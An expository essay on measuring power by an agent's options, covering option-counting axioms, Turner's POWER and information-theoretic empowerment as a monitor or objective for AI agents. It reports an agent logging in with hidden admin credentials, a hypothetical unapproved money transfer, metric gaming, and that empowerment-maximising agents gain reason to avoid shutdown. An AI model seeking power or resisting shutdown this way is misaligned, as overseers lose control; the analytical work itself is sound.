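# Measuring AI power by the options an agent has, without regard to what they are

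## What it means to measure power by options

An option-based measure of power rates an agent by what it could do, regardless of what it actually does. The agent may be a person, a firm, a robot or a computer program. Economists use such measures to compare how much freedom of choice people have. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use them to estimate how much influence an AI system has over its surroundings, and some want to build AI systems that protect the influence of the people around them. Many of these measures depend only on how many things an agent can do and how reliably it can do them. Under such a measure, an agent that can print a page in sixteen typefaces gets the same score as one that can launch sixteen missiles. This disregard for what the options are is the main attraction of the measures and the source of most complaints about them.

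### States, actions and goals

An *option* is an action, or a course of action, that an agent can take in its present situation. An agent's *option set* is all the options it has at one time (economists say "opportunity set"). For example, a diner's option set is listed on the menu. But most agents act many times, and their early actions change what they can do later, so the theory needs a model that includes time.

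The usual model is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of *states* (ways the world can be), actions, and the probabilities that an action taken in one state leads to another. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and the action, not on how the agent got there. The picture below simplifies the running example in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). Each arrow is an action that always succeeds.

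```
L2 <---> L1 <------ START ------> R1 <---> R2
       (stay)         |         (stay)   (stay)
                      v
                     OFF
                    (stay)
```

From START the agent can go left, go right or switch off, and it can never return to START. In the left room it can stay at L1 or move to L2, but it cannot stay at L2 and must return to L1 at once. In the right room it can stay in either place.

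A *policy* is a rule that fixes which action the agent takes in each state. Following a policy from a given state produces one future, which is a record of the states the agent visits and when. Turner and colleagues define the agent's options at a state as the set of all these futures. OFF has one future. L1 has two, since the agent can stay there forever or shuttle between L1 and L2. R1 has three, since the agent can stay there, cross to R2 and stay there, or shuttle between them. These counts make precise the remark that the right room leaves more open than the left one, and that either leaves more open than being off.

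Goals come in as a separate layer. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state, and a *discount factor*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count against earlier ones. If the agent passes through states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$, the value of that future is

$$R(s_0) + \gamma R(s_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2) + \dots$$

Suppose the agent's only goal is to be at R2, so R2 has reward 1 and every other state has reward 0, and let γ be 0.9. The best policy from START reaches R2 on the second step and stays there, which is worth 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1. Going left is worth 0, though the left room might be better under a different reward function. The states, arrows and possible futures in the picture don't depend on the reward function, so we can measure them without choosing a goal.

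### Blindness to content

A measure is *content-blind* when its value does not change if someone relabels the options or outcomes. Write $m(A)$ for the score of an option set $A$, and let $\pi$ be any reshuffling of the names of outcomes that gives each outcome exactly one new name. The condition is

$$m(\pi(A)) = m(A) \quad \text{for every } \pi.$$

If the left room is a library and the right room an armoury, swapping the signs on their doors doesn't change a content-blind score for going right, as long as the walls and corridors stay where they are. The swap preserves the structure, which consists of how many states there are, which of them lead to which, and with what probability. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) describe the information that their own measure of human power uses as "structural", in contrast to "semantic" information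 about what things mean.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses the same condition for choices under risk. An agent's position gives it a set of *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Two positions confer equal power if reshuffling the outcomes in the same way across all of the first position's lotteries turns them into the second's. Tarsney's reason is that the word "power" is ambiguous. It can mean the ability to bring about *what you desire*, and in that sense a ring of keys gives power to a burglar but not to a hermit. Someone who wants to predict an unknown agent's behaviour from its power can't use that sense, because it depends on goals they don't know.

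Goals are hard to determine. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to work on such problems, treats finding a definition of "goal" precise enough to measure an AI system's goals as an open problem. Human goals may be no easier to determine. Heitzig and Potham cite work arguing that people's goals change and that observers cannot identify them, so they relate a person's power to whatever that person might want. Ignoring what the options are also avoids arguments about what is good, because people who disagree about whether an outcome is worth having can still agree that it counts as one outcome.

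A measure of options can still depend on what the options are. POWER, the measure that Turner and colleagues propose, averages an agent's best attainable value over many reward functions, so it depends on which reward functions are included. They point out that if all the weight falls on the single goal of being switched off, the switched-off state gets the highest possible POWER. Only an average that treats every state alike is content-blind in the sense above. Heitzig and Potham likewise require a person's score to depend only on how attainable the goals are, not on which goals they are, but somebody still has to write the list of goals.

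Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions guarantees that an agent with unknown goals is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the lower. A version of his construction with four outcomes shows why. In position A, the agent may rule out any one outcome, and chance then picks evenly among the other three. In position B, the agent may raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that finds three of the outcomes fine and the fourth terrible prefers A, because it is certain to get a fine outcome there and has only a 5/6 chance of one in B. An agent that wants one particular outcome and cares for none of the others prefers B, where its chance of getting that outcome is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Which position carries more power therefore depends on which kind of agent is more common, and anyone who gives every position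 a single number and uses it to predict choices is assuming an answer to that question.

### An alarm or a target

Such measures have two uses. Measuring an AI system's own options can serve as a warning sign of how much power it has. A measure of people's options can instead be used as an objective for the system, so that it aims to leave people with options.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses transcripts of AI agents at work to estimate their *empowerment*, which is roughly the amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions carry about the states that follow. In one test, the researchers put the login details for an online shop's administration panel on a hidden page of the site and gave 182 tasks to an agent running on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The agent found the details and logged in 137 times. Estimated empowerment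 averaged 0.268 bits when it typed valid credentials and −0.094 bits when it typed invalid ones. (True empowerment cannot be negative, but the estimator is approximate.) The researchers did not specify in the estimator that logging in was important, so the method could be useful for monitoring agents without listing the worrying actions beforehand. But the agent needed to log in to do its job, so a person still has to judge whether an agent should have gained the reach that a jump in the estimate marks.

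*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, uses a cruder version of the same idea. It treats systems with more capabilities as inherently riskier and in need of stricter controls, particularly when those capabilities have a significant impact. That qualification makes the assessment depend on what the options are as well as how many there are.

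Heitzig and Potham take up the second use. Their AI system pursues an objective built from the power of all the humans it deals with, without forming a belief about what any of them wants. It needs only a model of how people would behave if they had a given goal and a model of how the world responds. They call it a "working hypothesis" that this is enough to make a system both safe and useful, and they leave the empirical testing to a companion paper.

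Errors matter more when the measure is used as an objective than when it is used as an alarm. A faulty alarm can go off for no reason or fail to go off, but a person who hears it can check what the agent has gained. When the measure is an objective and trivial options raise the score as much as valuable ones, a capable system has an incentive to produce the trivial ones, which are easier to create. Song and colleagues warn that optimizing for empowerment can encourage metric gaming and unsafe exploration.

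### Having an option, finding it and wanting it

An agent may have an option and be unable to find it. Song and colleagues distinguish the maximum empowerment an environment permits from the *effective* empowerment an agent achieves through its behaviour. When they removed the instruction to reason step by step before acting in a grid puzzle with movable boxes, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01, although the grid and its legal moves had not changed. A score computed from behaviour can therefore understate what a better model would do in the same environment, and a list of permissions can overstate what a weak model will manage.

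*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) makes a related distinction between an AI system's inherent capabilities and its *affordances*, the resources and opportunities its surroundings offer, such as internet access or permission to run code. Affordances are a practical thing to focus on because whoever deploys the system can grant or withhold them. People miss options too, so Heitzig and Potham build a model of people's limited rationality into their measure. A course of action that a person would never think of then adds little or nothing to that person's power.

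Whether an agent wants power is a separate question from how much it has. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition on which a system has the capability to do something if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". This definition leaves open whether the system will ever try. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) stresses the difference between claiming that power would help an agent reach most goals and claiming that agents with most goals will seek power. He writes that money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

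Tarsney is less reassured. If we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it seems no more likely to be averse to power than attracted to it, so it might still be more likely, on balance, to choose the more powerful position. He offers this as a natural supposition and leaves a full treatment to another paper. Thorstad's distinction stands either way, because predicting what an agent will do from the options it has requires a further premise about its goals.

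### The office agent

A small example lets us compare the measures on equal terms. An AI agent that does office work can take four actions: send the weekly report, book a meeting room, order supplies or archive old files. Each action is certain to lead to a different, permanent outcome. As a Markov decision process, this is one starting state with four arrows, each leading to a state where the agent stays.

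The developer could install either of two updates. The first adds 12 harmless layouts for the weekly report, which would bring the agent's total to 16 actions. The second adds one action, moving the company's money without approval, which would bring the total to 5. The people affected by the agent's work have 8 options, and the layouts would not affect those options. If the agent uses its new ability to move money, only 2 of the 8 remain.

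| | Agent's actions | People's options |
|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 4 | 8 |
| With 12 report layouts | 16 | 8 |
| With the money transfer | 5 | 8, or 2 once the agent has used it |

Nothing here is random, and the agent can find and carry out every action it has, so the difficulty about finding options doesn't arise. The difficulty about wanting them remains, because an agent that can make the money transfer but never does leaves people with all 8 of their options.

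The relabelling argument applies here too. Swapping the names of one report layout and the money transfer gives the agent with 16 actions eleven new layouts and control of the company's funds, but leaves its content-blind score unchanged. By simple counting, the layouts are a much bigger gain than the money transfer, 16 actions against 5, and empowerment and POWER rank the two updates in the same order. Yet hardly anyone asked to approve the updates would worry about the layouts first. This leaves open which update made the agent more powerful and which made it more dangerous.

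## Counting the available options

The simplest way to measure an option set is to count its options. The *cardinality rule* ranks a set $A$ above a set $B$ exactly when $|A| > |B|$, where $|A|$ is the number of options in $A$. The office agent starts with 4 options. It has 16 with the report layouts, or 5 with the money transfer instead.

Few people defend the counting rule as it stands, and even Pattanaik and Xu, the economists who gave its best-known justification, called it naive. *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990) proves that counting is the only rule that satisfies three plausible assumptions about freedom, so anyone who rejects the rule has to say which assumption is wrong.

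### Why unchosen options matter

Economists usually rate a set of options by the best one in it. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, questions this with the example of Jill, a graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. She becomes an engineer whether it is the only career open to her or she chooses it from a wide range of attractive careers, so the usual method rates the two situations as equally good. Foster thinks she has more freedom in the second, and a measure that reflects his view has to give some value to the careers she turns down.

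*Ranking Sets of Objects*, a survey by Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), collects several reasons to give that credit. Jill may want something else next year, or the engineering jobs may disappear, and then the other careers would be useful. John Stuart Mill argued that people develop their faculties by choosing. Robert Nozick held that people give their lives meaning by shaping them to a plan of their own. *Freedom of Choice*, a lecture by the economist Amartya Sen (1987), separates reasons based on the intrinsic value of freedom from those based on its instrumental role.

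These reasons for wanting a choice don't by themselves justify counting options. Barberà and colleagues remark that choosing between a good apple and a rotten one doesn't develop anyone's faculties, even though there are two options. The main argument for counting is its neutrality, since we can count careers without judging whether engineering is better than teaching.

The political philosopher Hillel Steiner defended counting outright. He divides the number of actions a person is free to do by the total number on a fixed list. The office example mentions 17 actions (the four original tasks, twelve layouts and the transfer), so Steiner's fraction is 4/17, or 0.24, before any update, 0.94 with the layouts and 0.29 with the transfer. These fractions rank the three versions of the agent in the same order as the plain counts. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative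 Liberty*, the philosopher Ian Carter explains that neutrality requires not counting a person as freer simply because the available options are more valuable.

### The three axioms

Let $A \succsim B$ mean that $A$ offers at least as much freedom as $B$, $A \succ B$ that $A$ offers more, and $A \sim B$ that they offer the same amount. Pattanaik and Xu assume that the ranking is transitive, so if $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$. They also assume three axioms.

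1. No choice: $\{x\} \sim \{y\}$ for any options $x$ and $y$. All one-option sets offer equal freedom.
2. Some choice: $\{x, y\} \succ \{x\}$ whenever $x$ and $y$ are different. Two options offer more freedom than one.
3. Independence: if $x$ is in neither $A$ nor $B$, then $A \succsim B$ exactly when $A \cup \{x\} \succsim B \cup \{x\}$. Adding the same new option to two sets does not change their order.

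A transport example helps show why the axioms are plausible. People in a town with only a bus have no choice of transport, and neither do people in a town with only a tram, so the no-choice axiom ranks the two towns equally. If the first town also gets a tram, its people gain a choice. And if a railway station opens in both towns, whichever town offered more freedom before should still offer more afterwards.

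Peter Jones and Robert Sugden proposed the no-choice axiom before Pattanaik and Xu did. Barberà and colleagues note that Pattanaik and Xu were unaware of the earlier proposal.

Together, the three axioms determine how any two finite sets compare, although none of them requires counting on its own. Only the some-choice axiom compares sets of different sizes, and it covers only two options against one.

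### Why only counting satisfies them

Take two sets with nothing in common, $\{x,y\}$ and $\{z,w\}$. The no-choice axiom gives $\{x\} \sim \{z\}$. Add $y$ to both sides, and independence gives $\{x,y\} \sim \{z,y\}$. The no-choice axiom also gives $\{y\} \sim \{w\}$, and adding $z$ to both sides gives $\{z,y\} \sim \{z,w\}$. Transitivity joins the two results:

$$\{x,y\} \sim \{z,y\} \sim \{z,w\}.$$

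So any two options offer as much freedom as any other two. Replacing the members one at a time also works for larger sets, by induction. Suppose that all sets with $n$ members offer equal freedom, and let $A$ and $B$ have $n+1$ members each.

If $A$ and $B$ share a member, removing it from both leaves two sets of $n$ members, which tie. By independence, putting the member back in both preserves the tie, so $A$ and $B$ tie.

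If $A$ and $B$ share no members, take some $x$ out of $A$ and some $y$ out of $B$. The remaining sets, $A'$ and $B'$, have $n$ members each, so they tie. Adding $x$ to both gives $A \sim B' \cup \{x\}$. But $B' \cup \{x\}$ and $B$ both have $n+1$ members and share the members of $B'$, so they tie by the previous paragraph. Transitivity gives $A \sim B$.

Now suppose $A$ has more members than $B$, and let $F$ be a subset of $A$ with as many members as $B$. We already know that $F \sim B$. Adding the remaining members of $A$ to $F$ one by one increases freedom at each step, because $\{f, g\} \succ \{f\}$ by the some-choice axiom, and independence preserves this order when we add the other members of the set we are enlarging to both sides. So $A \succ F \sim B$, and the larger set offers more freedom.

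In the office example, this means that an agent whose only actions are five ways of laying out the weekly report has as much freedom as an agent that can do the four original tasks and control the company's money. If the first agent could also use the other seven layouts and do the four original tasks, it would have more freedom than the second, with 16 actions to the second's 5.

The theorem only ranks sets of options. Squaring the counts or taking their logarithms would leave the ranking unchanged. So the axioms rank 16 options above 5 and 5 above 4, but they don't support the claim that the layouts add twelve times as much freedom as the transfer.

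Counting also fails when there are infinitely many options. A shopper can divide a budget between flour and oil in infinitely many ways, and so can a shopper with twice the money. Pattanaik and Xu later proposed conditions for such cases, and Barberà and colleagues explain that ranking by volume satisfies them. With two goods, volume is the area representing all the combinations a shopper can afford, so the richer shopper ranks higher.

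### Three dreadful options and three excellent ones

Suppose a prisoner can choose between losing a hand, a foot or an eye, and a graduate can choose between three excellent jobs. The cardinality rule gives each a score of 3. Sen objects that three dreadful options should not count as offering as much freedom as three excellent ones.

The proof makes sets of equal size tie by swapping members, so we can look for the faulty step. The first step ranks $\{\text{lose a hand}\}$ equal to $\{\text{first job}\}$ and relies only on the no-choice axiom. Sen attacks that axiom with a simpler example, which Barberà and colleagues quote. He wants to walk home from the office. In one situation he may only hop home on one leg, and in the other he may only walk normally. He has one option each time, but he thinks it absurd to call his effective freedom equal, because he would choose to walk if he could.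 In his words, the "idea of effective freedom cannot be disassociated from our preferences."

The some-choice axiom is open to a similar complaint. If Sen can already walk home, permission to hop is no use to him, but under the axiom his freedom must grow. This complaint is less damaging to counting, though, because the proof for sets of equal size doesn't use the some-choice axiom. Rejecting the axiom therefore doesn't explain what is wrong with the tie between the prisoner and the graduate.

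Foster tried to get a better ranking by keeping the no-choice axiom and weakening the other two. He first replaced the some-choice axiom with the milder claim that a second option never reduces freedom. The only rankings that then satisfy the axioms are counting and a trivial ranking on which all sets are equal. He next weakened independence so that adding the same option to both sets could produce a tie but not reverse their order. A tie is sensible if the new option is so good that it makes the old ones irrelevant. For example, a free taxi home would leave Sen as well off in the hopping case as in the walking case.

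Both changes together also allow rankings that count options up to a ceiling and ignore any beyond it. In the office example, a ceiling of 4 or less makes all three versions of the agent equal. With a ceiling of 5, the agents with 5 and 16 actions rank equally, and with any higher ceiling the agent with 16 ranks higher. Whatever the ceiling, the money transfer never ranks above the layouts, and the prisoner and the graduate rank equally. Foster concludes that the no-choice axiom is the key to the theorem, so a critic who wants quality to matter has to give up that axiom.

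Foster finds counting reasonable in one situation, when nobody can tell the options apart, because the count then leaves out nothing we could use. But we usually know something about what people prefer, and Foster thinks supporters of the no-choice axiom then have to explain why we should ignore it. Many economists have turned to rankings that use preferences. Others, including Klemisch-Ahlert (1993) in *Freedom of choice*, look at the range that the options span, partly because a count gives a near-duplicate as much weight as a very different option.

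### How much freedom, and how much it is worth

Sen's objection assumes that better options make a person freer. In *A Measure of Freedom*, Carter (1999) argues that how much freedom a person has is distinct from how valuable that freedom is. The man who may only walk and the man who may only hop have equally little choice, but the walker's one freedom is much more valuable to him. On this reading, the no-choice axiom is true, and Sen has shown something about the value of freedom.

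Economists also distinguish the extent of freedom from its value. In *Freedom of Opportunity*, a survey of the field, Ryan (2012) begins by asking which of the two a ranking concerns, and classifies the counting theorem as a result about extent.

Carter also distinguishes two kinds of value in freedom. Its *specific* value is the value of being free to do a particular thing, such as practise a religion or cross a street. Its *non-specific* value is the value of being free as such, whatever one is free to do. Jill's reserve careers suggest how freedom could have non-specific value. If she doesn't know what she will want in ten years, she has a reason to keep careers open today even though she can't say which will matter.

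If freedom has non-specific value, it makes sense to ask how much freedom people have overall and to want them to have more. If it has only specific value, we could instead list the freedoms that matter and check whether people have them. Carter's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry attributes roughly this second view to Ronald Dworkin and to the later work of John Rawls. They take talk of "maximal" or "equal" liberty to be about whether people have an adequate list of particular liberties, selected because of values other than liberty.

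This reply saves the no-choice axiom by weakening it. The prisoner still has as much freedom as the graduate, but whether the prisoner's freedom is worth having becomes a separate question. That position is coherent, and for some purposes it may be what we want, but we can no longer use the count to decide which option set to choose.

### Traffic lights and religion

The philosopher Charles Taylor's essay *What's wrong with negative liberty* (1979) contains a harder test, a comparison of Britain with communist Albania, which had abolished religion. Taylor supposes that Tirana has far fewer traffic lights per head than London. Only some Londoners practise a religion in public, mostly once a week, while nearly everyone is held up in traffic every day. An apologist who counted the acts each government restricts could therefore present Albania as the freer country.

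Taylor thinks this is absurd. A ban on worship is a serious loss of freedom because religion is central to many people's lives, while a red light is a trivial one. He concludes that we can't say how free people are without judging which of their purposes are significant.

One reply uses Carter's distinction between the extent of freedom and its value. Taylor has shown that the freedom to worship is worth more than the freedom to drive through a junction, but not that it is a larger quantity of freedom. Albanians could in principle have more freedom than Britons, even if their freedom is worth much less. However, Taylor's claim was about the word "free" itself. Most people who hear about the two countries will say that Britain is freer, and this reply implies that they are confusing extent with value.

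If every freedom has non-specific value, meaning it is worth a little simply because it is a freedom, then enough red lights ought to be a greater loss than a ban on worship. A defender of counting has to accept this conclusion or deny that the small values add up in this way.

The defender could also count combinations of actions, as Carter suggests in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. A law with a penalty may leave someone able to do the forbidden thing, but it removes the combinations in which they do it and then do something the punishment prevents. A rough calculation suggests that counting combinations alone doesn't resolve the British case. Suppose that in one year a Londoner has 52 chances to attend a service or stay away, and 365 chances to drive through a junction or wait. That makes $2^{417}$ possible combinations. A ban on attending leaves $2^{365}$ of them, and lights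 that are always red leave only $2^{52}$, so the lights still remove more combinations than the ban.

These numbers understate what the ban restricts, since religion also involves praying, teaching, publishing and bringing up children, whereas a red light only delays a driver for a minute. A fuller count might well show that the ban restricts more acts than traffic lights do. But people object to the ban without knowing the total, and if the count showed the opposite, they would blame the method of counting. This is strong evidence that significance is already part of what they mean when they compare how free two countries are.

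### When other people fear the options

In nearly all of these examples, the person who chooses also bears the consequences. But an AI agent's options matter mostly to other people, who would rather it didn't have some of them. The writers discussed above were not concerned with AI, so the application to AI agents that follows is an inference from their arguments.

The theorem applies unchanged to AI agents, because its axioms don't specify who chooses or who bears the consequences. The reasons for caring about freedom of choice are harder to apply. Mill and Nozick were thinking about what choice does for the life of the person choosing, whereas a company that installs new layouts wants better reports.

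The theorem also makes an assumption that matters more for AI agents than it did for Jill. Foster credits the economist Walter Bossert with pointing out that Pattanaik and Xu assume the chooser has complete control over the choice, so an undesirable option can't come about by accident. Under that assumption a bad option is harmless, because the chooser can always leave it alone. The people around an AI agent don't have that control over what it picks.

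Foster has an example close to their situation. A person selects a menu, and then a mortal enemy picks something from it. The person should choose the menu whose worst item is least bad, and adding items can only make matters worse. In the office example, people have 8 options, and the fewest the agent can leave them with is 8 before any update, 8 with the layouts and 2 with the transfer. Treating the agent as an enemy is harsh, so suppose instead that it picks one of its actions at random. People then keep 8 options on average with the layouts, and $(4 \times 8 + 2)/5 = 6.8$ with the transfer. Under either assumption, the transfer is the update to worry about. Both calculations still rely only on counting, but they count the options left to people instead of the agent's own.

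Independence becomes doubtful once an agent can act more than once. Suppose one agent can only submit invoices, another can only order stationery, and we rank them equal. Then we give both of them permission to approve invoices. The first agent can now approve its own invoices, which companies normally prevent by giving the two jobs to different people. The second agent has gained nothing comparable. Counting each pair of actions as a further option doesn't fix this, because both agents then have three options and still rank equal.

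Carter's distinction between extent and value is more useful here than it was against Taylor. Counting an agent's options can measure how much it is able to do without implying that it is better or worse for having more of them. People can judge separately how much those abilities would harm them.

Non-specific value may even have a negative counterpart. People who don't know what an agent wants or what its actions do have some reason to worry about each action it gains, because any of them could be harmful. If each new action has an independent 1 per cent chance of being seriously harmful, an update that adds twelve actions has about an 11 per cent chance of including at least one that is, compared with 1 per cent for an update that adds a single action. Someone who knew only the number of new actions would be right to worry more about the larger update. Foster found counting defensible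 in this situation. The people who approve the office agent's updates are in a different one, because they can read that one update adds report layouts and the other gives the agent access to the company's money.

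## Empowerment: how much an agent's actions determine what happens

Counting options treats every action as if it worked. But actions can fail, and two actions can have the same result, so an agent with many actions may still have little influence. *Empowerment* accounts for both problems by measuring how closely later events depend on what the agent does.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed the measure in *Empowerment* (2005). They wanted one score for how good a situation is for an organism or a robot, because the usual method is to design a new score for each task and adjust it by hand. Salge, Glackin and Polani open their 2013 introduction, also called *Empowerment*, by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open. Salge and colleagues attribute this to the value of being prepared, and they treat empowerment as a measure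 of preparedness. The same formula applies to a bacterium in sugar solution, a chimpanzee with a rank in its group and a person with a bank balance.

### Actions as signals

The measure comes from the theory of communication. A telegraph operator presses keys, and someone at the other end reads the marks. If each key always produces its own mark, the reader knows exactly which keys the operator pressed. If the line is dead, the reader learns nothing about the keys. Klyubin and colleagues treat an agent's actions as the keys and the later state of the world as the marks. An agent has influence to the extent that someone who saw only the later state could work out what the agent had done.

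The original version of empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence its own sensors, so influence that the agent can't perceive doesn't count. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, therefore describe it as measuring the options "available and visible to the organism". The office example below instead measures influence on states of the world, as if the agent could see all the effects of its actions.

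Let $A$ be the action and $S$ the later state. The *mutual information* between them is

$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A).$$

Here $H(S)$ is our uncertainty about the later state before we learn the action, and $H(S \mid A)$ is our uncertainty after we learn the action. We measure uncertainty in bits, using the formula $H(S) = -\sum_s p(s)\log_2 p(s)$. A fair coin flip has 1 bit of uncertainty, and four equally likely outcomes have 2, because two yes-or-no questions can identify which one occurred.

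Suppose the office agent chooses each of its four original actions equally often. The outcome has 2 bits of uncertainty, and learning the action removes all of it, so the mutual information is 2 bits. If the agent sends the report half the time and does each of the other three tasks a sixth of the time, the mutual information falls to 1.79 bits. If it always sends the report, the mutual information is 0, because we already knew the outcome.

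That last result is awkward for a measure of power, since the agent could have done something else. Klyubin and colleagues therefore take the maximum over all the ways of choosing between the actions:

$$\text{empowerment} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S).$$

Communication engineers call this maximum the capacity of a channel. For the office agent it is 2 bits, no matter how repetitive the agent's behavior is. Salge and colleagues stress that the probabilities behind the maximum are used only to score the agent's situation, not to predict its behavior.

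### The office agent in bits

When every action has a certain outcome, $H(S \mid A)$ is zero and empowerment is just the largest possible value of $H(S)$. Uncertainty is greatest when all the reachable states are equally likely. With $N$ reachable states, each then has probability $1/N$, and

$$\text{empowerment} = \log_2 N.$$

| | Reachable outcomes | Empowerment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 4 | 2 bits | |
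| With 12 report layouts | 16 | 4 bits | 2 bits |
| With the money transfer | 5 | 2.32 bits | 0.32 bits |

The ranking is the same as with simple counting because each action in the example has a different outcome. The two measures differ when several actions have the same outcome. If all 12 layouts produced an identical report, counting would still give 16 actions, but empowerment would stay close to its starting value.

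The theorem about counting only ranks sets of options. Taking the logarithm of the number of options also makes the differences between sets meaningful, because bits from independent choices add up. An agent that can pick one of 4 tasks and, separately, one of 8 people to notify has 32 combinations, or 5 bits, which is 2 bits for the task plus 3 for the person.

The logarithm also makes each new option count for less than the one before. The money transfer adds 0.32 bits to the score of an agent with 4 actions, 0.09 bits for an agent with 16 and 0.0014 bits for an agent with 1,000. Someone watching for jumps in the score would therefore be most likely to miss a new option in the agents that can already do the most.

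### When actions misfire

Suppose an agent has only two actions, sending the report and booking the room, and each misfires 10 per cent of the time by producing the other's outcome. If both actions were perfectly reliable, empowerment would be 1 bit. With the misfires, the best strategy is still to choose each action equally often, which makes the outcomes equally likely and gives $H(S) = 1$. But even when the action is known, there is a 90 per cent chance of one outcome and a 10 per cent chance of the other, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. Empowerment is therefore $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ bits.

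A failure rate of one in ten lowers the score by almost half, to 0.53 bits, because an observer who finds a booked room can never be sure that the agent meant to book it. Failures that are easy to recognise lower the score much less. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, consider a person with two possible goals whose attempts succeed 90 per cent of the time and otherwise end in an obvious failure. The result then carries 0.9 bits of information about the person's goal. They also derive 0.53 bits as the minimum for two goals and a 90 per cent success rate.

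If the two office actions misfired half the time, empowerment would be 0. If they misfired every time, it would be back to 1 bit, because the outcome would again reveal exactly which action the agent took. An agent that knew its actions were reversed could still get the result it wanted by choosing the other one. Its score would be just as high if it didn't know and got the wrong result every time.

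*Active Inference* (2026) applies the measure to AI systems and distinguishes objective from subjective empowerment. Objective empowerment uses the true probabilities and measures the control an agent could have, while subjective empowerment uses the probabilities the agent believes. An office agent that wrongly thinks the company has blocked transfers has 2.32 bits of objective empowerment but only 2 bits of subjective empowerment.

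The score also depends on whether we compute it for one situation or for several pooled together. Suppose someone swaps the buttons on a random half of days. The agent has 1 bit of empowerment on any given day. But if we pool the days, each button leads to each outcome half the time, and the score is 0. Salge and colleagues show that pooling never raises the score, so an agent that can tell its situations apart has at least as much empowerment as one that can't.

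Choosing all the actions equally often doesn't always give the maximum. Suppose the original office agent gains a fifth action, a faulty macro that carries out one of its four tasks at random. Counting gives 5 actions instead of 4, though the agent can't bring about anything new. The usual way to find the maximum is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Salge and colleagues describe:

1. Give every action the same probability, here 1/5.
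2. For each action $a$, compute how much its outcomes differ from the overall mix, $d_a = \sum_s p(s \mid a)\log_2 \frac{p(s \mid a)}{p(s)}$. Each ordinary task scores 2 bits, because it makes certain an outcome that otherwise has a probability of 1/4. The macro scores 0.
3. Multiply each action's probability by $2^{d_a}$, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat from the second step until the result stops changing.

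The macro's probability falls from 20 per cent to 5.9 per cent after one round and 1.5 per cent after two. It approaches zero with further rounds, and empowerment stays at 2 bits.

Noise can remove most of an agent's empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 50,000 states, each with eight actions and five outcomes, and drew the outcome probabilities at random. Average empowerment was 0.585 bits, compared with 2.32 bits for an agent that could bring about any of the five outcomes with certainty.

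### One step or many

An action's main effect may come later, so researchers often compute empowerment for sequences of $n$ actions and look at the state at the end. In the rooms from the start of the report, one step from START leads to L1, R1 or OFF, which gives 1.58 bits. Two steps can also end at L2 or R2, which gives 2.32 bits. Longer sequences add nothing, since no other states exist. At L2 the agent has to return to L1 at once, so its one-step empowerment is 0, but its two-step empowerment is 1 bit.

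An agent that is switched off has 0 bits of empowerment over any horizon. Salge and colleagues equate zero empowerment with death and remark that maximising empowerment gives an agent a natural reason to avoid death. An AI system with that aim would have the same reason to avoid being switched off.

These calculations count only the final state. From either room, the agent can end up in one of two places, so L1 and R1 tie at 1 bit each. Turner and colleagues consider the whole path, and they count three futures from R1 and two from L1. Empowerment can also be calculated over whole paths. Over two steps, there are three possible paths from L1 and four from R1, which gives 1.58 bits for L1 and 2 bits for R1.

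Scoring whole paths can give a very different result from scoring final positions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who score whole paths, describe a board with seven switches on which a person may flip one switch or none at each of three steps. There are $8 \times 8 \times 8 = 512$ possible paths, or 9 bits, but only 64 possible final positions, or 6 bits, because the order of the flips doesn't affect the final position. The switches serve none of the person's goals, but this doesn't change either figure.

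A longer horizon could reverse the ranking of the two office updates. It changes nothing in the example as it stands, because the outcomes are permanent. But if the agent had to spend the transferred money on one of 28 different purchases, it could bring about 32 outcomes over two steps, or 5 bits, against 4 bits for the agent with the layouts. Money is useful mainly for what it can buy later, which a one-step score doesn't count.

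Most calculations of empowerment fix the sequence of actions in advance. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues let each action depend on what has happened so far. This can raise the score but not lower it, because fixed plans are still allowed. Salge and colleagues expected such feedback to make little difference in most situations but to need far more computing.

Even fixed plans soon become too numerous to check one by one. An agent in a maze that can move in four directions or stand still has $5^n$ possible sequences of $n$ actions, which is 3,125 for five steps and nearly 10 million for ten. If every move succeeds, a program can just count the squares within reach. With no walls nearby, the agent can reach 61 squares in five steps (5.93 bits), but from the corner of a large empty grid it can reach only 21 (4.39 bits). If moves can fail, the program needs the probability of every result of every sequence.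 *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) calls the exact value of empowerment "notoriously expensive to compute", and researchers often train neural networks to approximate it.

Continuous quantities cause another difficulty. A robot arm can stop at infinitely many angles, so its empowerment would be infinite if its sensors were perfect. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) keeps the score finite by adding random noise to the sensor. The score then depends partly on the sensor's precision, so a figure in bits means little on its own. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) therefore treats the horizon and the resolution as part of the score's definition.
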